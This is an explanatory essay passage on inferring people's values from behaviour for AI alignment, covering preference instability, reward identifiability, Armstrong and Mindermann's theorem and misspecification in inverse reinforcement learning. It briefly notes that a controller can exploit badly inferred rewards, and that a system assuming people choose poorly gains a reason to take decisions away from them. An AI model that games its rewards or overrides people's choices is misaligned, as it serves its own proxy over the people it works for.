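People's opinions about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save others, are also only moderately stable. A study quoted by Ethical Psychology asked people for the same judgements three times, six to eight days apart, and found a correlation of 0.66 between rounds. On average, people revised 14% of their judgements, dropped 5% and adopted 6% new ones. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), the researchers' own summary on Imperfect Cognitions, adds that changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into the third. People who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less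 likely to change. We would expect more of the changes to last if people had changed their minds for good reasons, so the results look more like variation around a fairly settled view.

### When a video or a conversation changes the answer

People's answers can also change because of what they experienced beforehand. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help train a self-driving car by comparing pairs of clips of it. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious way of driving, both legal. Before comparing the clips, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video.

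People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well, but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for caution. The difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

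Stable preferences could also explain this experiment's results. Everyone may have had the same stable wish to avoid accidents, and the video may have changed only their beliefs about how well the car could drive. As in Romeo's case, a method that ignored beliefs would mistake this difference in beliefs for a difference in values.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Before writing their second piece of advice, three-quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. After each piece of advice, everyone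 completed part of a standard questionnaire about their values.

Compared with reading the fixed text, the conversations moved people's priorities towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale. Most of the change came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which participants considered without any AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain part of the effect.

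Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities active during a particular judgement from a person's broader ranking of values, which usually changes over years. Their results are evidence that the active priorities can shift within minutes. A chatbot that inferred someone's values from such a conversation could record a concern for achievement that the conversation had strengthened, then base career advice on it for months.

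### Lasting values behind changing preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. A ranking of someone's preferences doesn't include the reasons for it, and without those, they say, an AI system is unlikely to predict correctly what the person would endorse in a new situation.

They describe decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by separate standards, such as beauty or honesty. They then weigh those standards against each other, if they can, and decide on the basis of the resulting ranking. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats and scores them like this:

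| | Quietness | Closeness to friends | Total if quietness counts for 60% | Total if quietness counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Flat B | 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

If the estate agent starts by talking about traffic noise, quietness may count for 60%, and the person will prefer flat A. If a friend rings first, quietness may count for only 40%, and the person will prefer flat B. The preference reverses even though the person still values both quiet and friendship and has the same opinion of each flat. An observer would therefore be right to infer that the person values quiet, but wrong to infer a fixed preference for flat A. Preference reversals between bets could work the same way.

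Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one would risk severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. Someone might rank neither country above the other without finding them equally good. If they found them exactly equal, a small bonus in one country would make them prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't. An ordinary utility function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must be equal.

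This account lets mentalists accept much of the evidence that people construct preferences. Values and standards of evaluation would be the lasting mental states, and many preferences would be temporary products of them. Guala could also say that the flat hunter has a stable disposition to prefer flat A after hearing about noise and flat B after hearing from a friend. Neither reply explains non-attitudes, because a rater who scores a greeting at random may have no relevant value to draw on.

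If someone gives unstable answers, picking answer A over answer B 75% of the time, a reward model can record this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable when the person weighs real considerations differently on different occasions. But the same 75% could come from a rater who always picks the answer on the left, if A was on the left three-quarters of the time. Randomising the order would reduce that rater's figure to about 50%.

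Weak preferences are also easy to mistake for guessing. A rater who picks A 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, has a 62.5% chance (0.75² + 0.25²) of giving the same verdict twice, compared with 50% for a guesser. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20, we would expect 12 or 13 matching verdicts from the rater with the weak preference and 10 from the guesser, but the guesser's total will differ from 10 by two or more about half the time by chance. A developer who removed everyone with few matching verdicts would therefore lose some people with real but weak preferences. More repeats would help to separate these people from guessers, but would not show which values their preferences came from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that people's decisions alone may contain too little information to show that.

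## Whether behaviour can single out one set of values

Suppose we know exactly what a person would do in every situation and what each action leads to, and the person never wavers. A reward function is identifiable if such data would leave it as the only candidate, given the assumptions of the behavioural model. Several candidates usually remain even with this much information. Some differ only in their units, while others attribute opposite wishes to the same person.

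### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, if every action has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal because none earns more than another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) explains the difficulty informally by saying that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

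The mildest ambiguity is that the scale and zero point of the rewards are arbitrary, as they were for the coffee drinker's utilities. Rescaling the rewards and the noise together is harmless, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, points out that adding the same number to every reward is safe only when the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose a commuter's reward is −1 for every minute on the road, so a 20-minute route scores −20 and a 30-minute route scores −30. Adding 2 to the reward for each minute changes the scores to 20 and 30, so the commuter should now take the slower route.

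A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Under the softmax rule, the chances of choosing actions a and b reveal only a difference:

σ ln(P(a)/P(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

Q is the long-run value of an action (its immediate reward plus the value of whatever is likely to follow), and σ is the noise scale. Three actions give only two independent differences. If a person faces ten situations with three actions in each, we need 30 rewards, but their choices provide only 20 independent numbers, one too few for each situation.

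Rawat and Rust give the general form of what remains open. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average of h over the situations that may follow) − h(s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and β is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with this one. The new rewards lead to the same behaviour as the old ones because they raise or lower the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount. Computer scientists call this change potential-based shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that, for a softmax chooser, every reward function that produces the same behaviour has this form. A better algorithm couldn't distinguish the two sets of rewards because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026)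 explains, the data would look identical under both.

### When the difference matters

Suppose Nadia takes the bus to a swimming pool every Saturday. The table shows two reward functions for her, with no discounting of the future. The second comes from the first by shaping, with h equal to 7 at the pool and 0 everywhere else.

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
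| At home: take the bus to the pool | −2 | 5 |
| At home: stay there | 0 | 0 |
| At the pool: swim | 5 | −2 |
| At the pool: leave without swimming | 0 | −7 |

In the first set of values, Nadia enjoys swimming and puts up with the bus. In the second, she loves the bus and dislikes swimming, but dislikes leaving without a swim even more. In both, the trip is worth 3 to her and, once she is at the pool, swimming is worth 5 more than leaving. We therefore couldn't tell which set is right however many ordinary Saturdays we observed.

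If the bus fare rises by the equivalent of 4 units, the trip is worth −1 under both functions, and both predict that she will stay at home. If roadworks instead force the bus to turn round and bring her straight back, the ride is worth −2 under the first function, which predicts that she will stay at home, and 5 under the second, which predicts that she will go. The two functions agree when the cost of an action changes but can disagree when the action leads somewhere else. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some important predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour, so an economist can sometimes forecast correctly without knowing what people want.

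They also describe a reward function that fits any softmax chooser perfectly without explaining their choices. With the noise scale set to 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The long-run value of every situation is then zero, so the person has no reason to think ahead. Under this reward function, Nadia would take the bus because taking the bus is itself rewarding, even if her real reason is to get to the pool.

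Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Setting Nadia's reward for going home to zero would likewise select the first function. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous". If Nadia actually hates leaving without a swim, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly but be wrong about her values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes the result more modestly, as one representative of all the reward functions that fit.

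Another approach is to let rewards depend on the situation but not on the action. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from demonstrations. When researchers disabled two of its legs, a controller trained only to imitate failed completely, but one that had learned a separate reward function found a new way to crawl. The mathematical guarantee for this method requires that the same action in the same situation always have the same result, and it doesn't cover people who care about how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

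The most direct remedy is to watch Nadia during the roadworks too. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that we can identify a softmax chooser's rewards, apart from a constant, if we observe the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine what the person would want in another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behaviour also doesn't determine rewards in places the person never goes. If Nadia has never entered the café at the pool, we can give its cakes any reward that wouldn't have tempted her in.

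Beliefs that had no visible effect on an agent's past behaviour can also change what it does in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that knows exactly how each treatment affects its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Two versions of the system could have the same goal and have behaved identically so far, yet recommend opposite treatments for the new patients because they have different beliefs about how the disease works. Similarly, Nadia might take the bus during the roadworks only because she hasn't heard about them.

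### Any reward can fit any behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if we have to infer that as well. They call the behavioural model a planner. It is a rule that takes any reward function and returns the behaviour that would result, so it contains all of a person's foresight, bias and weakness of will. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with behaviour π if

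p(R) = π

They assume that an AI system already knows π completely, so it can learn nothing more by watching.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So unless we restrict which planners are possible, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

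Someone eats an apple every morning and cake every evening, and could have either food each time. Here are five ways to interpret this behaviour, with the reward for each food at each meal.

| Reading | Morning apple | Morning cake | Evening apple | Evening cake | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |
| Always gets what they want | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward |
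| Never gets what they want | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower reward |
| Wants apples but is tempted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher in the morning, the lower in the evening |
| Wants cake but is restrained | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Picks the lower in the morning, the higher in the evening |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations degenerate, and anyone can construct them for any behaviour. A friend might offer either of the last two. In the fourth, the person means to eat well but gives in when tired, and in the fifth, the person would love cake for breakfast but worries about what the family would think.

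All five readings predict the same meals, but they call for different help. A health app should leave the second person alone and swap both of the third person's meals. It might hide the cake in the evening for the fourth and encourage the fifth to relax at breakfast.

Asking the person doesn't get round the theorem, because answering is also behaviour. If the person says "I wish I didn't eat so much cake", the remark can be part of the routine under the first reading, and one more choice that goes against what the person wants under the third. To count the remark as evidence of temptation, we have to assume that people usually try to say what they think.

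Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an AI assistant could do. Regret is the gap between the reward a plan earns and the most that any plan could have earned. For every plan, some reward function gives a regret of at least half the largest possible. Suppose the assistant serves one of the two foods at each meal, and rewards can range from −1 to 1. Its regret is then at most 2 per meal, or 4 a day. For any fixed menu, some reward function makes that menu the worst possible, with a regret of 4. If the assistant tosses a coin at each meal, its expected regret is never more than 2, and no other plan can guarantee less.

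This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including absurd ones, so we can't use it to estimate how well an assistant would do with real people. But we need some reason that doesn't come from the behaviour to say that the absurd ones are unlikely.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work for inferring people's values from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

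The degenerate pairs are always among the simplest compatible pairs. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than that program. For example, we can write the second reading by taking the program and adding one line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever it does and another that picks the action with the highest reward.

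Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds just as little complexity. If we change the sign of every reward and also make the planner treat high rewards as low ones, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. This turns the person who wants apples but is tempted by cake into a person who wants cake but is restrained. We can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation, even though they want opposite things.

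Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair will usually be longer than a degenerate one, because it has to specify how biased each choice is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair for those people would need to include differences like this. It would also depend on who wrote it, since American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices are rational even within one culture.

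Other ways of measuring simplicity don't help much. Choosing the simplest reward function leads to a person who wants nothing, while choosing the simplest planner leads to one who always gets what they want. We could require the two parts to be about equally complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this would allow mixtures, such as someone who follows a routine in the morning and acts on their wants in the evening. They also consider counting the time a program takes to run, and reach much the same result.

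These claims are weaker than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and they offer the claim that sensible pairs are longer only as an informal conjecture.

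A comparison with physics suggests how the conjecture could fail. A physicist explains an orbit with a few laws and the planet's starting position and speed. A degenerate rival with no laws would have to list the planet's position at every moment, which would make it far too long. A shorter rival could use the laws to calculate the list, but it would then contain the physicist's theory plus a few extra lines. Similarly, if people really have wants and act on them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour may calculate what someone with those wants and weaknesses would do. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer. So the conjecture partly depends on whether wants help to produce behaviour, which mentalists and behaviourists disagree about.

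The reversed pairs would remain. Physicists could swap the labels on positive and negative charges and the theory would be just as simple, because the choice of labels makes no difference. A functionalist could say something similar about the person who never gets what they want. Part of what makes a state a want is that people tend to act on it, so someone who always acts against their "wants" has had them labelled backwards. But this doesn't help with the tempted and restrained readings, because in each, the person acts on their wants at one meal out of two.

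This is a problem for anyone who uses compactness to decide whether a value is real, as Dennett's criterion suggests. "Apple in the morning, cake in the evening" is a real pattern by that test, but the tempted and restrained readings shorten a list of meals equally well. Brown and Jones made different predictions about Ella, so either could be proved wrong, whereas the two readings of the meals always predict the same behaviour. Neither compactness nor successful prediction can therefore show whether the person wants the cake.

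### Is there no fact, or is it only hidden?

The theorem is compatible with there being a fact about what the person wants, because it concerns only what we can infer from behaviour, and two people who behave identically may still differ in other ways. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money.

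Alice may want the money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. We could tell them apart if we could see how she decided. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

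A mentalist can therefore accept the theorem and say that we need evidence about how people decide as well as what they decide. A strict behaviourist has more trouble, because if a preference is only a pattern of choice, the tempted and restrained readings describe the same preference, and no fact could make one reading better than the other. That might be acceptable in a theory of demand, since both people buy the same amount of cake, but it gives an assistant no basis for deciding whether to hide the cake.

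The theorem also affects the dispositional view, because π includes everything the person would do as well as everything they have done. Guala could reply that the person has two dispositions, one to choose apples in the morning and one to choose cake in the evening, and that economists don't need to know more. This reply is consistent, but it means "tempted" describes something other than a preference.

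Even if we could look inside the person, we would still have to interpret what we found. We can read Alice's decision procedure only if we know that one quantity in it stands for her chance of winning and another for Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for a human we would have to work out what the "symbols" in the brain mean. In an online exchange with Armstrong, a commenter asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Brain data could still rule out some of the readings. For example, if it showed no conflict or anticipation of pleasure when the person ate in the evening, temptation would be a poor explanation of those meals.

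Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison fits reward functions that describe what a person ought to do better than ones that describe what the person wants. Whether someone wants to eat less cake, for example, is a factual question, and it is hard to answer because evidence is lacking.

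### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Watching the person in more environments solves Nadia's problem but not this one. If we move the apple-and-cake eater to a new kitchen, some planner can still make any reward function fit the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say that we need normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

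For example, we might assume that people choose better when they choose in advance. If the person orders the evening's food at lunchtime and picks an apple, that assumption favours the reading that they want the apple but are tempted by cake. Without the assumption, we can't tell from the order which reading is right, because someone who wants cake but is embarrassed to order it in front of colleagues would also pick the apple.

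Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and when they act against it, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must already share some normative assumptions. This is encouraging for developers, who could try to identify these assumptions and build them into their methods. But agreement doesn't make the assumptions true. If everyone in an office believes that nobody really wants cake for breakfast, they will misunderstand a colleague who does, and seeing the colleague eat it won't correct them because they will take it for a lapse.

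The choice of assumptions also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an app shows the person so many adverts for cake that they start eating it in the morning too. A system that assumes people always choose what they want will infer that the person now wants cake and that the app has helped them. A system that allows for manipulation could keep the original reward function and count the extra cake as a loss. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if a system assumes people are bad at getting what they want, it has a reason to take decisions away from them.

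### Learning from cases where the reward is known

We can also learn how behaviour relates to rewards from examples in which we already know the rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and the correct reward for a sample of situations. The network learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without any assumption that the behaviour was sensible.

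The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm, using up to 1,280 training tasks with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled situations in each. In one test the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the recordings showed it only reaching towards the target. They then trained a new controller on the inferred rewards. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means ending no closer than at the start. A controller trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

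The method also worked when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, provided each wrong place corresponded to only one right place. A network trained on enough known cases can learn that this arm always misses in the same way, and correct for it. The method avoids the theorem because the known cases show which planner produced the behaviour.

This method requires training cases for which the right answers are known. In these experiments the researchers knew them because they had written the rewards into the simulator. The behaviour must also come from the same source in training and in use, and the data must cover the situations that matter. When the data didn't cover them, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a controller could exploit without doing the task. The method can also need a lot of data. On a difficult version of the pick-up task, reducing the training set to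 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each cut the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

It is hard to see where the right answers about what people want would come from. We can assume that chess players want to win, and then study their mistakes, but those mistakes may have little to do with how people choose cake. We could use what people say they want, but then any faults in their statements would carry over into the values the method infers.

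Even with correct answers, the method can learn only what the behaviour reveals. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its estimate approaches the average of the rewards of people who behave the same way. Suppose that among people who eat apples in the morning and cake in the evening, 70% want apples and 30% want cake. With enough data, the method would give apples a reward of 0.7 and cake 0.3 for all of them. An app that used these numbers would hide the cake from everybody, including the 30% who want it.

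### Watching people learn

Most methods assume that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

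In the first case, the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one, but can't recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose someone orders ramen on every visit to a restaurant, starting with the first. They may like ramen much more than the other dishes, or they may like all the dishes equally and never bother to change. Both possibilities fit the definition of a no-regret learner, so observing more visits won't show which is true.

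In the second case, the person follows the softmax rule using their current estimates of how good each option is, which gradually become accurate. The observer counts how often the person chooses each option and uses the rule to infer the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total error. If the person learns at a certain typical rate, the limit on the average error varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices would reduce it to about a tenth.

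The softmax learner reveals more because they make more mistakes. Someone who sometimes orders the curry and almost never the salad shows that they value the curry closer to the ramen than the salad, whereas someone who always orders their favourite shows only which dish that is. But this inference works only if the mistakes follow the softmax rule and we know how noisy the person's choices are. The person must also have tried every option, and the limit becomes much weaker if they choose some options very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that real people don't fit the rule exactly.

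Observing how the person learns can't by itself separate the tempted and restrained readings either. Suppose they start eating apples in the evening as well, and after a year have given up cake altogether. They may have discovered that they like apples more, become better at resisting temptation, or become so restrained that they no longer have cake even when they want it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people's estimates move towards their true rewards, which would rule out the third explanation. That assumption would be wrong for someone developing an eating disorder, and observing more meals would make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

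## How a wrong model of the chooser produces false values

A beginner at chess loses most games. A program that assumes the beginner plays well, apart from occasional slips, can explain the losses only by inferring that the beginner wants to lose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention this among several cases in which a method mistakes something else about a person for a preference. Once the program has assumed a behavioural model, it can adjust little except the reward function, so any mismatch between the model and how the person really chooses, which researchers call misspecification, tends to distort the inferred rewards. Behaviour alone can't show which behavioural model is right, so developers must choose one on other grounds, and they need to know how much harm a wrong choice does.

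### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a method that allows for temptation and ignorance as well as random slips. In one example, a woman called Alice sets off on foot for lunch by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes close to a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started, so she took a poor route whichever meal she wanted.

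If Alice makes only random slips, this was a large one. The alternative is that she is biased towards the present. In a standard model called hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away counts for only this fraction of its full value:

1 / (1 + kd)

Here k sets how strongly the person discounts the future. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, lunch at the café is worth 10, and the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop.

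| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut now | Value of the café now |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the doughnut shop | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 6.00 | 3.33 |

She sets out for the café but gives in at the door of the shop, although the café's total value to her is higher the whole time. Beth, who has similar tastes, knows that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

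If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have made the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. A method that assumes she knows everything about the shops excludes this explanation, so it has to attribute the detour to temptation, a slip or a liking for long walks.

In another of the researchers' examples, a person walks to lunch three times, eating doughnuts twice and taking Beth's longer route to the café once. A method that allows only for random slips infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The method that also allows for bias towards the present gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, even though they went there less often. That probability depends partly on how likely the researchers assume very erratic behaviour is before seeing the person's choices, and would be higher if they assumed such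 behaviour was less likely.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. If people equated preference with the most frequent choice, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts. But 54% is only 27 of the 50 people, which is about the split that guessing would produce.

A separate experiment supports the temptation account better. In it, 120 people saw earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either Alice's route or Beth's. On average, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other people saw one of the routes without the earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. They were more likely to mention a mistaken belief or a plain preference than temptation, so the temptation account seems to depend on already knowing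 what the walker likes.

Because the walkers are imaginary, the researchers could compare their results only with other people's opinions, and they say that finding a better standard is a priority. A richer behavioural model can also produce false values. Someone who loves doughnuts but once wanted something different might make the same three trips, and an assistant using this method might wrongly try to keep them from eating doughnuts.

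### How much error a method can tolerate

Let f be the behavioural model that a method assumes, and g the way the person really chooses. Each takes a reward function and returns behaviour. If the person's true reward function is R*, the method observes g(R*) and looks for a reward function R such that

f(R) = g(R*)

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call f "ε-robust" to this mismatch if every R that solves the equation is within a distance ε of R*. They also require f to be this accurate when the model is right, and to be able to produce any behaviour that g can. Their distance compares how two reward functions rank all the plans a person could follow. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs of reward functions.

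In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate had already worked out which errors the three most common behavioural models tolerate. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best plans as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank every plan the same way.

| Assumed model | Inferred best plans are right if | Inferred ranking of all plans is right if |
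|---|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| People follow the softmax rule | People take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Nothing is wrong except the noise scale |
| People get a bonus for variety | The error meets a condition that is hard to put into words | Nothing is wrong except the size of the bonus |

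The softmax rule is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect choice. A wrong noise scale is harmless by either standard because, as with the coffee drinker, it changes the size of the differences in utility but not their order.

The weaker standard also explains why the softmax rule fails in the doughnut case. That standard allows for many kinds of error, as long as the option people choose most often is the best one for them. Someone who gives in to temptation on two days out of three doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a smoker who would rather quit.

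### Small errors about patience and odds

Methods that deal with sequences of actions also need a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes later. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that researchers often choose this rate somewhat arbitrarily. Estimates from studies of people vary widely.

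Suppose Leila cares only about money and treats £1 next year as worth 91p today. She pays £1,000 into an account that will return £1,105 in a year, which is worth £1,005.55 to her now. A method that assumes 90p instead of 91p values the return at £994.50 and calculates that she has lost £5.50. To explain her choice, it has to add a reward of at least £5.50 for the act of saving, even though Leila doesn't value saving for its own sake.

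The penny matters because the cost and the return nearly cancel out, so a small change reverses the result. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct values. Two years later they proved that, for some true reward functions, the inferred one can be about as wrong as an unrelated one, however small the error in the discount rate. The only exception is an environment where people's actions make no difference to what happens next.

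The same is true of errors about the environment. Suppose Omar accepts a bet on a fair coin that wins him £100 or loses him £99, an average gain of 50p. A method that puts his chance of winning at 49% calculates an average loss of £1.49, and may infer that he took the bet because he loves gambling. The map error in Nottingham had the same effect.

Tiny differences in the behaviour itself can also have a large effect. The softmax rule gives opposite rankings of coffee and tea to someone who chooses coffee 50.1% of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, though we would need to observe about a million drinks to tell them apart with much confidence. The measure that Skalse and Abate use ignores how strong a preference is, so confusing these two people counts as the largest possible error. This makes the result sound worse than it is, because if someone really is almost indifferent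 between coffee and tea, it hardly matters which one they get.

All these theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a behavioural model fail the test, even if the model works well for nearly everyone. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that ruling out unlikely reward functions might avoid some of the failures. For example, if we knew that only one event mattered to a person, the discount rate would no longer affect which plans were best for them. But it is difficult to rule out strange reward functions without also ruling out the true one.

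Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan were more hopeful in 2022. They agreed that small biases can in principle cause enormous errors, but found that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions include a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide, and a technical condition that nobody has shown to be typical. They also object to measuring error by the numerical gap between rewards, because two reward functions can be very close numerically but rank the options in opposite orders. For example, one might give coffee 0.01 and tea 0, while the other gives coffee 0 and tea 0.01.

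Experiments suggest that better models help. Skalse cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that tested many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Researchers have also tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead of writing it by hand, but have run into serious practical difficulties.

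A method can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shop runs out of apples but the method still counts them as an option, it will infer that every customer who buys a pear prefers pears to apples. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues showed that mistakes of this kind can be catastrophic.

### Clicks and what people say they want

Suppose a smart pantry reorders whatever its owner eats fastest. The owner eats crisps whenever they are in sight and then regrets it, so the pantry keeps ordering crisps. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but even better predictions would not stop it ordering food the owner regrets eating. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call cases like this inversion problems, because developers have to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it. They argue that algorithms should infer mental states as well as predict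 behaviour.

This is good advice, but the developer still needs a behavioural model. A pantry designed on the assumption that its owner is weak-willed will stop ordering crisps for people who enjoy them without regret. To avoid that, the developer needs other evidence, most obviously what people say they want.

On social media, what people engage with often differs from what they say they want. An audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues found that its engagement-based ranking favoured angry political posts, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight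 other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but showed no such preference in their engagement.

The researchers chose these people because they showed a gap, so we can't use the sample to estimate how common such gaps are. The recruitment figures give a rough idea, since only four of the 38 people who passed the other checks had no gap. But the definition was loose. People had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news and gave that type of post no more than one coin. An even split of ten coins among eight posts would be 1.25 each, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection.

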